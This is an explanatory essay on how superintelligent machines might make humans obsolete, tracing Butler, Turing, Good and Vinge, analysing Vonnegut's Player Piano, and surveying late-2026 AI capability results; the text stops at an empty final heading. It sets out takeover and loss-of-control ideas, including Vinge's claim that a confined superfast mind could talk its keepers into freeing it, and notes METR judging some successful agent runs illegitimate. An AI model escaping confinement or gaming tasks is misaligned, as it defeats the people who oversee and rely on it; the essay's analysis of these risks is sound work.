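# How superintelligent machines might make humans obsolete, in fiction and in argument

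## What it means for humans to become obsolete

Humans become obsolete when they no longer serve a purpose they used to serve, usually because machines serve it better. Since the nineteenth century, novelists and essayists have imagined the extreme case, in which machines outdo people at all work and people sit idle, live on as domestic animals, or die out. Mathematicians and computer scientists took up this possibility in the mid-twentieth century, and economists, philosophers and the heads of technology companies argue about it today.

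The philosopher John Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines obsolescence as the state of no longer being useful or used. He treats it as relative to some goal or standard. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor well but be obsolete because the software and networks around it have changed. People become obsolete when their abilities no longer match what their society requires. This can happen because their abilities decline, because society's requirements change, or because rivals, in this case machines, improve. Danaher's example is the "human computers", people who once did arithmetic by hand for scientific and military research. Their skill didn't decline, but digital machines raised the standard beyond human reach, so nobody had a reason to train successors.

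### Four losses

Someone who fears obsolescence may fear losing paid work, purpose, power over decisions, or safety and life. Writers often treat these losses as one, although any of them can happen alone.

The human computers lost their paid work but kept their votes and their lives, and they could look for purpose elsewhere. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, imagined the same split on a much larger scale in a 2025 interview that Graham quotes in *Work in the Future*. He suggested that the world will not need humans for most things, but that humans will decide which things those are. The general form of this loss is economic obsolescence, in which production and growth no longer need human labour.

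People can lose their sense of purpose while keeping their jobs. Graham also describes a restaurant in South Korea that uses a machine to prepare ramen. A worker there had less to do than before, but spoke of losing the pride of cooking. Conversely, an activity can keep its purpose after machines surpass people at it. Computers have long been able to beat people at chess, but people still work hard at the game and enter tournaments because, as Danaher points out, they value playing more than anything it produces. He therefore doubts that humans could become obsolete at everything at once, since they have no fixed list of purposes for machines to exhaust. This is a good argument about purpose, but it doesn't protect wages or political power, because employers and governments judge people by results.

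People might lose their power over decisions and nothing else. Suppose the officials of a prosperous country approve whatever an AI system recommends on taxes, courts and defence, because none of them can follow its reasoning. After a generation, nobody knows how to govern without it. The officials still have their jobs and the citizens are safe and busy, but none of them controls what the country does. This is disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence what happens to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right, even if people survive and prosper. Delegation alone does not meet the paper's definition, because people who can still replace the system or reverse the arrangement have kept their power.

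People can also die without losing anything else first. Suppose a government at war orders an automated weapon to destroy a city, and the weapon works as designed. The people it kills had jobs and plans until then, and a human decided to attack. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even a far larger disaster would not cause extinction unless the scattered populations that remained also failed to survive and adapt.

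### Capability and control

Which of these losses is possible depends partly on how capable the machines are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the mental work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines it as a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. AGI would be enough to threaten most office work. Stories in which machines rule usually assume superintelligence, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that much more limited systems can create serious control problems if organisations deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

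Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what people want. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against human wishes. A takeover involves loss of control, but people can also lose control without one, by handing over one task after another, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

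A machine could make humans obsolete without hating anyone or even being conscious. A system built for a different objective may select actions that bring it more resources or keep it running, because those actions help with the objective. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, whether this happens depends on the system and the constraints around it, so it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

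### From Butler to Vinge

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Taylor and Dorin recount that Butler, a young Englishman, had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony and was influenced by it. In the letter he applied Darwin's theory to machines. He wrote that plants had followed minerals, animals had followed plants, and a "mechanical kingdom" was now following the animals at a far greater speed. In his account, usefulness to people played the role for machines that natural selection played for living things. He gave the example of the small watch, descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He concluded that people were "creating our own successors" and would in time become the inferior race.

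Butler expected the machines that succeeded us to be kind. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than in his wild state. Butler thought machines would look after people because they could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves without human help. But he noted that machines already helped to make other machines, and that their dependence on people would end if they ever came to reproduce entirely on their own. The letter closes with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler added that if people found such a war impossible, this only proved that their servitude had begun.

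Much of the letter is a joke, but the question of whether humans depend on machines or machines on humans has remained central to the subject. Butler expanded the letter into "The Book of the Machines", a part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a society that has already fought its war against machines. According to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, the citizens have banned most mechanical inventions and destroyed every machine from roughly the previous 300 years. The novel thus added to the letter's prediction a policy of banning machines before they become dangerous.

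Alan Turing, the British mathematician and pioneer of computing, cited *Erewhon* by name in 1951. By then computers existed, and British newspapers had predicted that humans would become "moronic button-pushers" in the service of an "aristocracy of super-minds", or go extinct (quoted in an Oxford University Press blog post, 2018). In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued against the claim that nobody can make a machine to think for you. He proposed a machine that would start simple and learn from experience. It would keep "indexes of experiences", ordered lists of the situations it had met, what it had done in each, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

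Turing thought that once such a method had started to work, the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described. He was relaxed about jobs, or pretended to be. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of unemployment, but thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Readers disagree about how much of this he meant. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings, dismissed the passage on machines taking control as comic-strip stuff, while others see it as serious satire of intellectuals who guarded their own authority. In either case, Turing had replaced Butler's slow breeding of machines with a mechanism that an engineer could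 try to build.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument on which most later writers rely. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that other authors often date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. From there the steps are short:

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
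2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
3. Its successors could do the same, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the last step, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for instance, ends the sentence just before it, which makes the sentence read like a promise. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but in a 1959 lecture he had said that the explosion would free people from work and might end in either utopia or extermination. He said then that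 the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea of the explosion to that lecture. Good (1962) also proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending more to reach that of a human baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine.

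Whether an explosion follows depends on step 3. A machine may improve its own design but find each further improvement harder than the last. If each round of redesign yielded half the gain of the round before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, however many rounds followed. Good's steps do not rule this out. Chalmers, restating the argument, adds that each stage follows only if nothing intervenes. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

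Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, added a date and a much darker account of the consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the future stop working. He saw four routes to it: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

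Vinge thought Good had left out the most disturbing part, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that people could not prevent such machines, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else builds them first. Confinement would also fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that set it free. Any rules strict enough to make the machine safe would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the unsafe ones. These are thought experiments, and the argument from competition is the most persuasive because it does not depend on guessing what a superhuman mind is like.

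Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived. The human race might die out, or governments might decide that they no longer needed citizens, an idea he took from Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. He added that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and pointed to the different ways in which people treat animals. If he was wrong, he wrote, progress in hardware would level off because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

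### What the stories hope and fear

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
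| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control connects the two halves of each pair. Ease and obsolescence belong together because the same machine can bring about both by doing work that people used to do. People who own the machine, or can count on a share of what it makes, gain leisure, while those who depended on wages can no longer sell their work. Cave and Dihal do not offer the scheme as a forecast. They note that such perceptions may be quite detached from the real technology but can still influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it.

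In the stories, obsolete humans meet one of three fates. They may become redundant, as in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), where machines do the work and a few humans remain in charge. They may become pets, kept in comfort but on the machines' terms, much as Butler expected. Or they may become pests that the machines get rid of to free up the land and energy people use. Butler's machines had a practical reason to keep people alive, since they could not reproduce without them. Machines that could build and repair themselves would not have this reason, so people would be safe only if the machines had another.

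## How the machine economy of Player Piano works

Few writers have worked out human redundancy in as much practical detail as Vonnegut (1952) did in his first novel, *Player piano*. He explains who pays the people whom machines have replaced, how they get their houses, and which tests decide their careers, so a reader can examine the novel's economy much like a proposal for a real one. The novel is set in Ilium, an invented town in New York State, ten years after a great war. Managers, engineers and civil servants live on one side of the river, beside the automatic factories of the Ilium Works, and almost everyone else lives across the river in Homestead. Paul Proteus, the thirty-five-year-old manager of the Works, has the highest income in town but growing doubts about his work.

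Vonnegut had seen the beginnings of this kind of factory at General Electric, where he worked after the Second World War and where his job included interviewing scientists and engineers about their inventions. In 1949 he saw a computer-operated milling machine cut rotors for jet engines and gas turbines, work that had been very expensive when machinists did it. The men working on the machine expected small control boxes and punched cards to run all sorts of other machines. Vonnegut later said that the idea made perfect sense and wasn't vicious, but that it was "too bad for the human beings who got their dignity from their jobs", as quoted in Miller's Book Review. He kept to this view in the novel, where the engineers mostly mean well and the goods are better and cheaper.

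### A war and a tape recording

Automation spreads through Ilium because the factory workers are away at war, and the managers and engineers learn to produce with almost no workers. In peacetime the engineers would have had to force out people still at their lathes, but with the workers gone they avoid that conflict until the new system is running. The country also puts its factories under a single National Manufacturing Council during the war, and keeps the council afterwards because it has cut so much waste. When the veterans come home, some riot and smash machines, and the authorities jail thousands under antisabotage laws.

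The replacement of one worker, a machinist named Rudy Hertz, shows how the technique works:

1. A foreman picks out Hertz as his best man.
2. Paul and two other young engineers connect a recording apparatus to the controls of his lathe.
3. Hertz turns a shaft for a small electric motor, and the apparatus records his movements on tape.
4. A loop of the tape then drives other lathes, and Paul can switch in enough of them to make one, ten, a hundred or a thousand shafts.

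The engineers take Hertz across the street for a beer. He doesn't quite understand the apparatus, but he is proud that they chose him out of thousands. He is still proud years later, when he meets Paul in a Homestead saloon and puts a nickel in the player piano in Paul's honour. As the keys move by themselves, he says you can almost see "a ghost sitting there playing his heart out", without noticing that this also describes his own tape.

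The tape also leaves out everything about Hertz except his skill. Paul remembers that when people ran the machines, hangovers and family quarrels showed up in the products, and rejects climbed every year from about 5 December until Christmas. He estimates that even his oldest and most worn group of automatic lathes wastes only a tenth of what it wasted under human control.

An AI model trained on records of human work gets its skill in a similar way. Most of the people who wrote the text or code had no idea how others would use it. Once a company has trained the model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. As with Hertz, the skill can spread while demand for skilled people falls.

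Hertz's tape holds one sequence of movements for one shaft, and a different part would need a new recording. A trained model, by contrast, learns patterns from the work of a great many people and can apply them to tasks that none of them did. It can therefore threaten much of an occupation at once, whereas tapes threaten machinists one part at a time. The tape is more faithful, though, because it repeats what a competent man did, while a model can make errors that nobody in its training records made.

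### Who gets a job

A computer called EPICAC XIV sets production levels. It fills thirty-one chambers of Carlsbad Caverns in New Mexico, and Vonnegut based it on ENIAC, a thirty-ton computer that the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in 1946. The first EPICAC planned the war. EPICAC XIV calculates how many refrigerators, door knobs and packs of pinochle cards the country can have, and at what price. An engineer at Paul's plant then sets the machines to make the number of refrigerator backs ordered. EPICAC XIV also calculates how many engineers, managers and civil servants the plan needs, which test scores separate useful men from useless ones, and how many soldiers and labourers the economy can support.

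The National General Classification Tests determine who goes to college. James Lasher, a chaplain and anthropologist, tells Paul in the saloon that six hundred young people, including his son, competed for twenty-seven places. He later admits that he has no son and was only baiting Paul, so his figures may be unreliable, although Paul sees nothing odd in them. Each graduate receives a machine-made profile of his abilities, which personnel machines read as holes in a card. Everyone's IQ is on public record at the police station. Money and family still help a little. One dull young engineer owes his post to a senior manager who approved of his bloodline.

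Good scores do not make a career safe. Bud Calhoun, a gifted inventor who manages the petroleum terminal, builds a device that does his job better than he does. The petroleum industry then abolishes his job classification, putting him and seventy-one others out of work. He receives five hundred dollars from the suggestion system, the largest award of the year. Paul thinks Bud should design machines for a living, but Bud's card records no aptitude for design, and the personnel machines rely on the card. Nobody in the story can overrule the test, even though the working device proves it wrong.

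Anyone without an income who cannot do a job better than a machine must choose between the army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks". Soldiers sign on for twenty-five years and drill with wooden rifles, because the army gives them real ones only when they land overseas. The Corps mends roads and flushes drains. On the bridge into Homestead, Paul finds about forty of its men standing around while one patches a hole about two feet wide.

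Bartenders, police officers, firemen, cab drivers, athletes and some craftsmen still have work because machines would cost too much in their trades. The engineers give the workers no credit for this. Vonnegut also lets a very few people keep their jobs because customers prefer a person. Paul and his friends once designed a fully automatic saloon with germ-killing lamps and scientifically shaped seats. It drew long queues on its first day but was nearly empty within a week, while a dirty, badly lit bar almost next door, with a human bartender, was a great success.

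### How the money goes round

Ewing Halyard, a State Department official, explains the finances to a foreign visitor, the Shah of Bratpuhr. Industry is still privately owned, and a committee of business leaders coordinates it. The government taxes personal incomes and the part of industry's income that once went to labour. It uses the money to pay the soldiers and the Corps, who spend it on the goods the machines make.

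Some invented figures show why the tax matters. Suppose a factory used to sell $100 worth of refrigerators and pay $60 in wages. After automation it pays only $5. If the owners keep the other $55, the former workers have no money for refrigerators, and the factory loses customers unless the owners spend the $55 themselves. If the government takes the $55 and pays it out, households can buy as much as before. They can buy more if automation has lowered prices, as Halyard claims it has. The labour share, the part of national income that workers earn, has shrunk, and a payment from the state replaces the lost wages.

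Edgar Hagstrohm, whom the personnel machines select as the statistically average American, paints for the Corps in Chicago. He lives with his wife Wanda and two children in a prefabricated house, one of three thousand in the development. Before he receives his pay, payroll machines deduct payments for the house, its contents, the car and a combined health, life and old-age insurance, leaving him thirty dollars to spend as he likes. When he has finished paying for one set of appliances, newer models replace them.

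Halyard praises these deductions because they protect the country from booms and slumps. They also make EPICAC's forecasts much easier, since sales are easy to predict when customers can't refuse to buy. Halyard tells the family's visitors about a "crazy neighbor" from his childhood who spent all his money on an electric organ while still cooking on a kerosene stove, but Edgar sympathizes entirely with the neighbour.

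Nobody starves under the distribution system. When Paul worries about the displaced workers, his wife Anita replies that they have the same food, clothes and shelter they would have if they still ran machines badly, and he can't find an answer. But workers once lived by their labour, which they could withhold, and now they depend on a payment that others decide. Citizens still vote, but their votes would do little to protect their pay, because EPICAC and a national board of industry do the planning. The president they have elected, Jonathan Lynn, is a former television performer who reads out speeches that other people write. Halyard reflects that politics and government now exist side by side and hardly touch.

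### Citizens and Takaru

The Shah's country has only two classes, the Elite and the *Takaru*, or slaves. When he sees the Corps at work on the bridge, he asks who owns these slaves. Halyard explains that they are citizens, with free speech, freedom of worship and the vote. The Shah happily concludes that "citizen" means *Takaru*. He later calls soldiers on parade *Takaru* too, and asks what makes them obey if they are not slaves. A general says patriotism does.

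Halyard is right that no one legally owns Edgar Hagstrohm. But the Shah judges by whether these people decide anything about their own lives, and by that measure he is hard to refute when he calls them slaves. The people of Homestead have kept their rights and their safety but have lost their work and nearly all their power.

A housing manager shows the Shah the Hagstrohms' kitchen, where appliances wash, dry and cook in seconds. The Shah asks what Wanda Hagstrohm is in such a hurry to get to, and the manager answers, "Live!" When the interpreter asks Wanda how she does that, she mentions television and the children. Her ultrasonic washer has been broken for a month, and she says washing clothes in a tub is a relief because it gives her something to do. Vonnegut slants the scene to make his point, and the real evidence on life without work is more mixed than the scene suggests.

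### Three revolutions, and Norbert Wiener

Paul gives a speech about what he calls the Second Industrial Revolution. His secretary, Katharine Finch, asks whether there will be a third, and between them they arrive at this scheme:

| What machines devalue | How far it has gone in the novel |
|---|---|
| Muscle work | Complete |
| Routine mental work | Nearly complete |
| Human thinking | Begun, in specialised fields, with computers such as EPICAC |

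Paul says he hopes he won't live to see the last step. Yet even during the story, work that seemed to require thinking comes to be seen as routine. Katharine mainly decides which visitors may enter the plant. After watching her do it once, Bud sketches a box with two rows of buttons, one for the visitor's rank and one for the purpose of the visit, and a red and a green light for the answer. He says policy is a reflex and needs no thought. Katharine protests that she makes all sorts of special decisions, and bursts into tears. Soon afterwards Paul overhears Bud saying that it would not be hard to replace "him" with a gadget too, and guesses that Bud means Paul.

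The first two steps come from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Paul credits. In his book *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and that the coming one would devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions. After that, he argued, people of average ability or below would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He expected skilled scientists and administrators to survive, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the factories. Ilium's ruling class is made up of such scientists and administrators.

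Wiener concluded that society would need to rest on values other than buying and selling. Vonnegut tests a less drastic remedy, keeping the market and giving people money so that those with nothing to sell don't go hungry. Lasher says that Americans learned for generations to worship competition and economic usefulness, and then the engineers took both away. He used to preach that work was nothing compared with the life of the spirit, but his former congregation has lost its work and found that what remains is not enough. If he is right, an income solves only part of the problem Wiener described.

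Wiener was an obvious model for a novelist who distrusted the uses of science. Ginger Strand, in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, recounts that he made national news in January 1947 by cancelling a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military had funded it. According to Moon Traveller Herald (2024), a personal blog, Vonnegut sent Wiener the novel's galley proofs, and Wiener objected to a character named after John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, and asked why Vonnegut didn't change the name. A blog is thin evidence for this exchange, and it blurs the character's identity. He is Ludwig von Neumann, a political scientist who helps lead a revolt against the machines. Strand notes that Wiener and the real von Neumann were good friends, so a complaint about the name would be easy to understand. It would not show that Wiener disagreed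 with the book's economics, much of which was his own.

### The revolt and the repairs

Lasher expects someone to offer the displaced a new faith and promise that they will feel needed again, and he then helps to supply one. His organisation, the Ghost Shirt Society, takes its name from the shirts that some Plains Indians wore in the Ghost Dance movement around 1890, believing that bullets could not pierce them. Paul's friend Ed Finnerty, a brilliant engineer who has walked out of a high post in Washington, joins it. Paul's superiors want him to inform on Lasher and Finnerty. He tries to leave the system instead, but the Society drugs him and makes him its figurehead because everyone knows his family's name.

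Police raid a meeting and arrest Paul, and the government puts him on trial. Riots break out and the crowd frees him. The rebels had meant to choose which machines to destroy, but the crowd wrecks everything, useful or not. The revolt resembles the war on machines that Butler called for in 1863, but its success in Ilium lasts only roughly until the army surrounds the town.

Among the wreckage, Paul and the other leaders of the revolt find a crowd around a broken machine that sells an orange drink almost nobody likes. Bud Calhoun is fixing it with the help of a tall man from the Corps. Earlier in the book, this man repaired Paul's car with a gasket cut from the sweatband of his hat, and said the money Paul gave him was the first he had earned in five years. Now he is happy again. People are already searching the rubble for parts to build other gadgets. The leaders have a drink and give themselves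 up.

The gasket scene suggests that the people of Ilium rebuild the machines that made them useless because they miss fixing things, not because they are stupid. The tall man had missed that work, and the wrecked town gives him plenty of it, but his satisfaction will last only until the machines work again. The army therefore has little to do with why the revolt fails. The rebels have no plan for an economy that would keep needing people's skills, and the skill that people most enjoy using is the one that creates automation.

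Splice Today describes the book as being about "a systems man who learns how to make his own choices", and considers this its happy ending, if it has one. Paul becomes braver, but other people make most of his important decisions for him, including the decision that he will lead the revolt, and his growth does nothing for Homestead. Miller's Book Review connects the novel to present fears that AI will take over intellectual work as automation took over manual work. The comparison fits the tests, the tape and Bud's lost job, but it can make the book sound more prophetic than it is, because Vonnegut stopped well short of imagining machines that can do everything.

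### A computer without aims

EPICAC XIV answers questions from facts that people feed it on punched tape, and it has no wishes of its own. President Lynn announces that EPICAC is as far above the wisest man who ever lived as that man is above a worm. Impressed, the Shah kneels and asks it a sacred riddle. When the machine only hums and clicks, he gets up disappointed and calls it *baku*, a false god. EPICAC never tries to gain resources or protect itself. Engineers make each new version by adding more tubes, so the story involves no intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

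Vonnegut had already written about a computer with desires in his short story "EPICAC" (1950). A mathematician who works the night shift asks the computer, EPICAC, for help courting a colleague, Pat. It writes love poems for her, which the mathematician passes off as his own, and falls in love with her itself. When he explains that a woman cannot marry a machine, it burns itself out overnight, leaving behind enough poems for five hundred wedding anniversaries. The computer in the novel has the same name but no feelings, so nobody in Ilium can blame it for what has happened to them.

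Human beings are to blame, and they are still in charge. Engineers decide which machines to build, managers enforce the hiring rules, and the police and the army answer to people. In the terms researchers now use, *Player Piano* depicts extensive economic obsolescence and disempowerment but no takeover and no loss of control by humanity as a whole, because the people who lost control lost it to other humans. This leaves some hope, since the rulers could change the tests, automate fewer jobs or share power if anyone persuaded or forced them to.

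The managers' position is not secure, however. Bud has lost his job, Katharine may be next, and Paul has heard the joke about himself. Vonnegut never shows what would become of the managers once machines could manage, but they would then be as unnecessary as the people of Homestead already are.

Vonnegut took the idea to its conclusion in a short passage of his second novel, *The Sirens of Titan* (1959). Salo, a messenger from the planet Tralfamadore, is a machine, like everyone else from his planet. According to a Tralfamadorian legend, the planet once belonged to creatures that were neither efficient nor dependable. They believed that everything must have a purpose and spent most of their time trying to find their own. Each purpose they found seemed too low for them, so they built machines to serve it and looked for a higher one. The machines did everything so well that the creatures finally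 asked them to find out what the highest purpose was, and the machines honestly reported that the creatures had no purpose at all.

The creatures hated purposeless things, so they began to kill one another. They were bad at that as well, so they gave the job to the machines and were soon extinct. The machines never rebel in the legend. They carry out every task their makers give them, including the killing, and they would have been harmless if the creatures had not treated usefulness as the only reason to exist. Salo has been crossing the universe for hundreds of thousands of years with a sealed message from his fellow machines. When he opens it, he finds a single dot, which means "Greetings" in his language.

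## How much mental work machines do now

Vonnegut's managers keep their jobs because the computer EPICAC cannot manage. Most later scenarios assume AGI, which would not have that limit. No system tested by late 2026 qualifies as AGI. The best ones can finish some tasks that take an expert a working week, and in November one of them helped prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. They still do badly at work that can't be graded against an answer key.

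### Ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the most widely quoted measure of what AI models can do. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon is therefore predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people twelve hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes.

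The curve is logistic. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, it has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Take *b* = 1, an invented value, and a horizon of twelve hours. The agent then has an even chance on a twelve-hour task, but reaches 80% only on tasks of three hours and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. An employer who wants to stop checking the work cares about the last of these figures, and people who quote the graph usually quote the first. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at much the same rate, so the gap between them isn't closing.

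GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. Metavert adds that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate. By October, METR listed several newer models without a horizon.

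*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, presents new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but the doubling time falls within the range of 104 to 158 days that METR had estimated from earlier data. If the trend held, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year and pass a full working year of 2,000 hours in about twenty months.

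Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. A program can score every task in the original set, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR itself lists these differences from real work. Witkin also calls the sample of human testers small and biased, but this objection is weaker against the trend than against the level. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The first objection matters more, because progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to untidy ones.

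### Proofs that a computer can check

Machines have come furthest in mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI grouped the hardest problems of its FrontierMath test into Tier 4. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between strong models. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in the test and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

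AI models are also attempting mathematics beyond test problems, whose answers are already known. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check an argument step by step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as solved problems. OpenAI's most celebrated earlier claim, on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, is also still awaiting formal recognition. Many people find that result credible, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but some accuse OpenAI of using mathematicians' unpublished research,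 which the company denies.

The Riemann hypothesis has a firmer status. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, it equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers from the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, checked it within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describe how:

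1. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, so he had not proved something easier under the same name.
2. Dozens of people recompiled the files and found no errors.
3. Several independent programs checked an exported copy of the proof, which kept them away from any malicious code in the original files.
4. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

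The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president has since said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft guide to its methods, the kind of work that Turing predicted in 1951 would fall to intellectuals. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the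 proof to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to understand.

By Alpöge's own account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. Anthropic had not judged the prospects very well either. In August it had said that it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof.

### Work without an answer key

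Developers improve models at mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. It works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. It is less suited to choosing a research direction, because years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results of METR's November tests, which included work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised, but he thinks much more testing is needed.

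*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own office and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general ability. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample. Still, models had scored highly on Epoch's hardest mathematics test two or three months earlier, so a high test score evidently doesn't guarantee useful office work.

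OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November, look better, but they mostly compare the model with other models. OpenAI says, for instance, that it passed a test of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of its rival Claude Fable 5.2. A law firm can't tell from that whether it can do without a junior lawyer. A more informative figure, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), is that the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts. It failed at least once on the other 37.5%, and whoever uses the answers has to catch those failures.

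### AI research inside the companies

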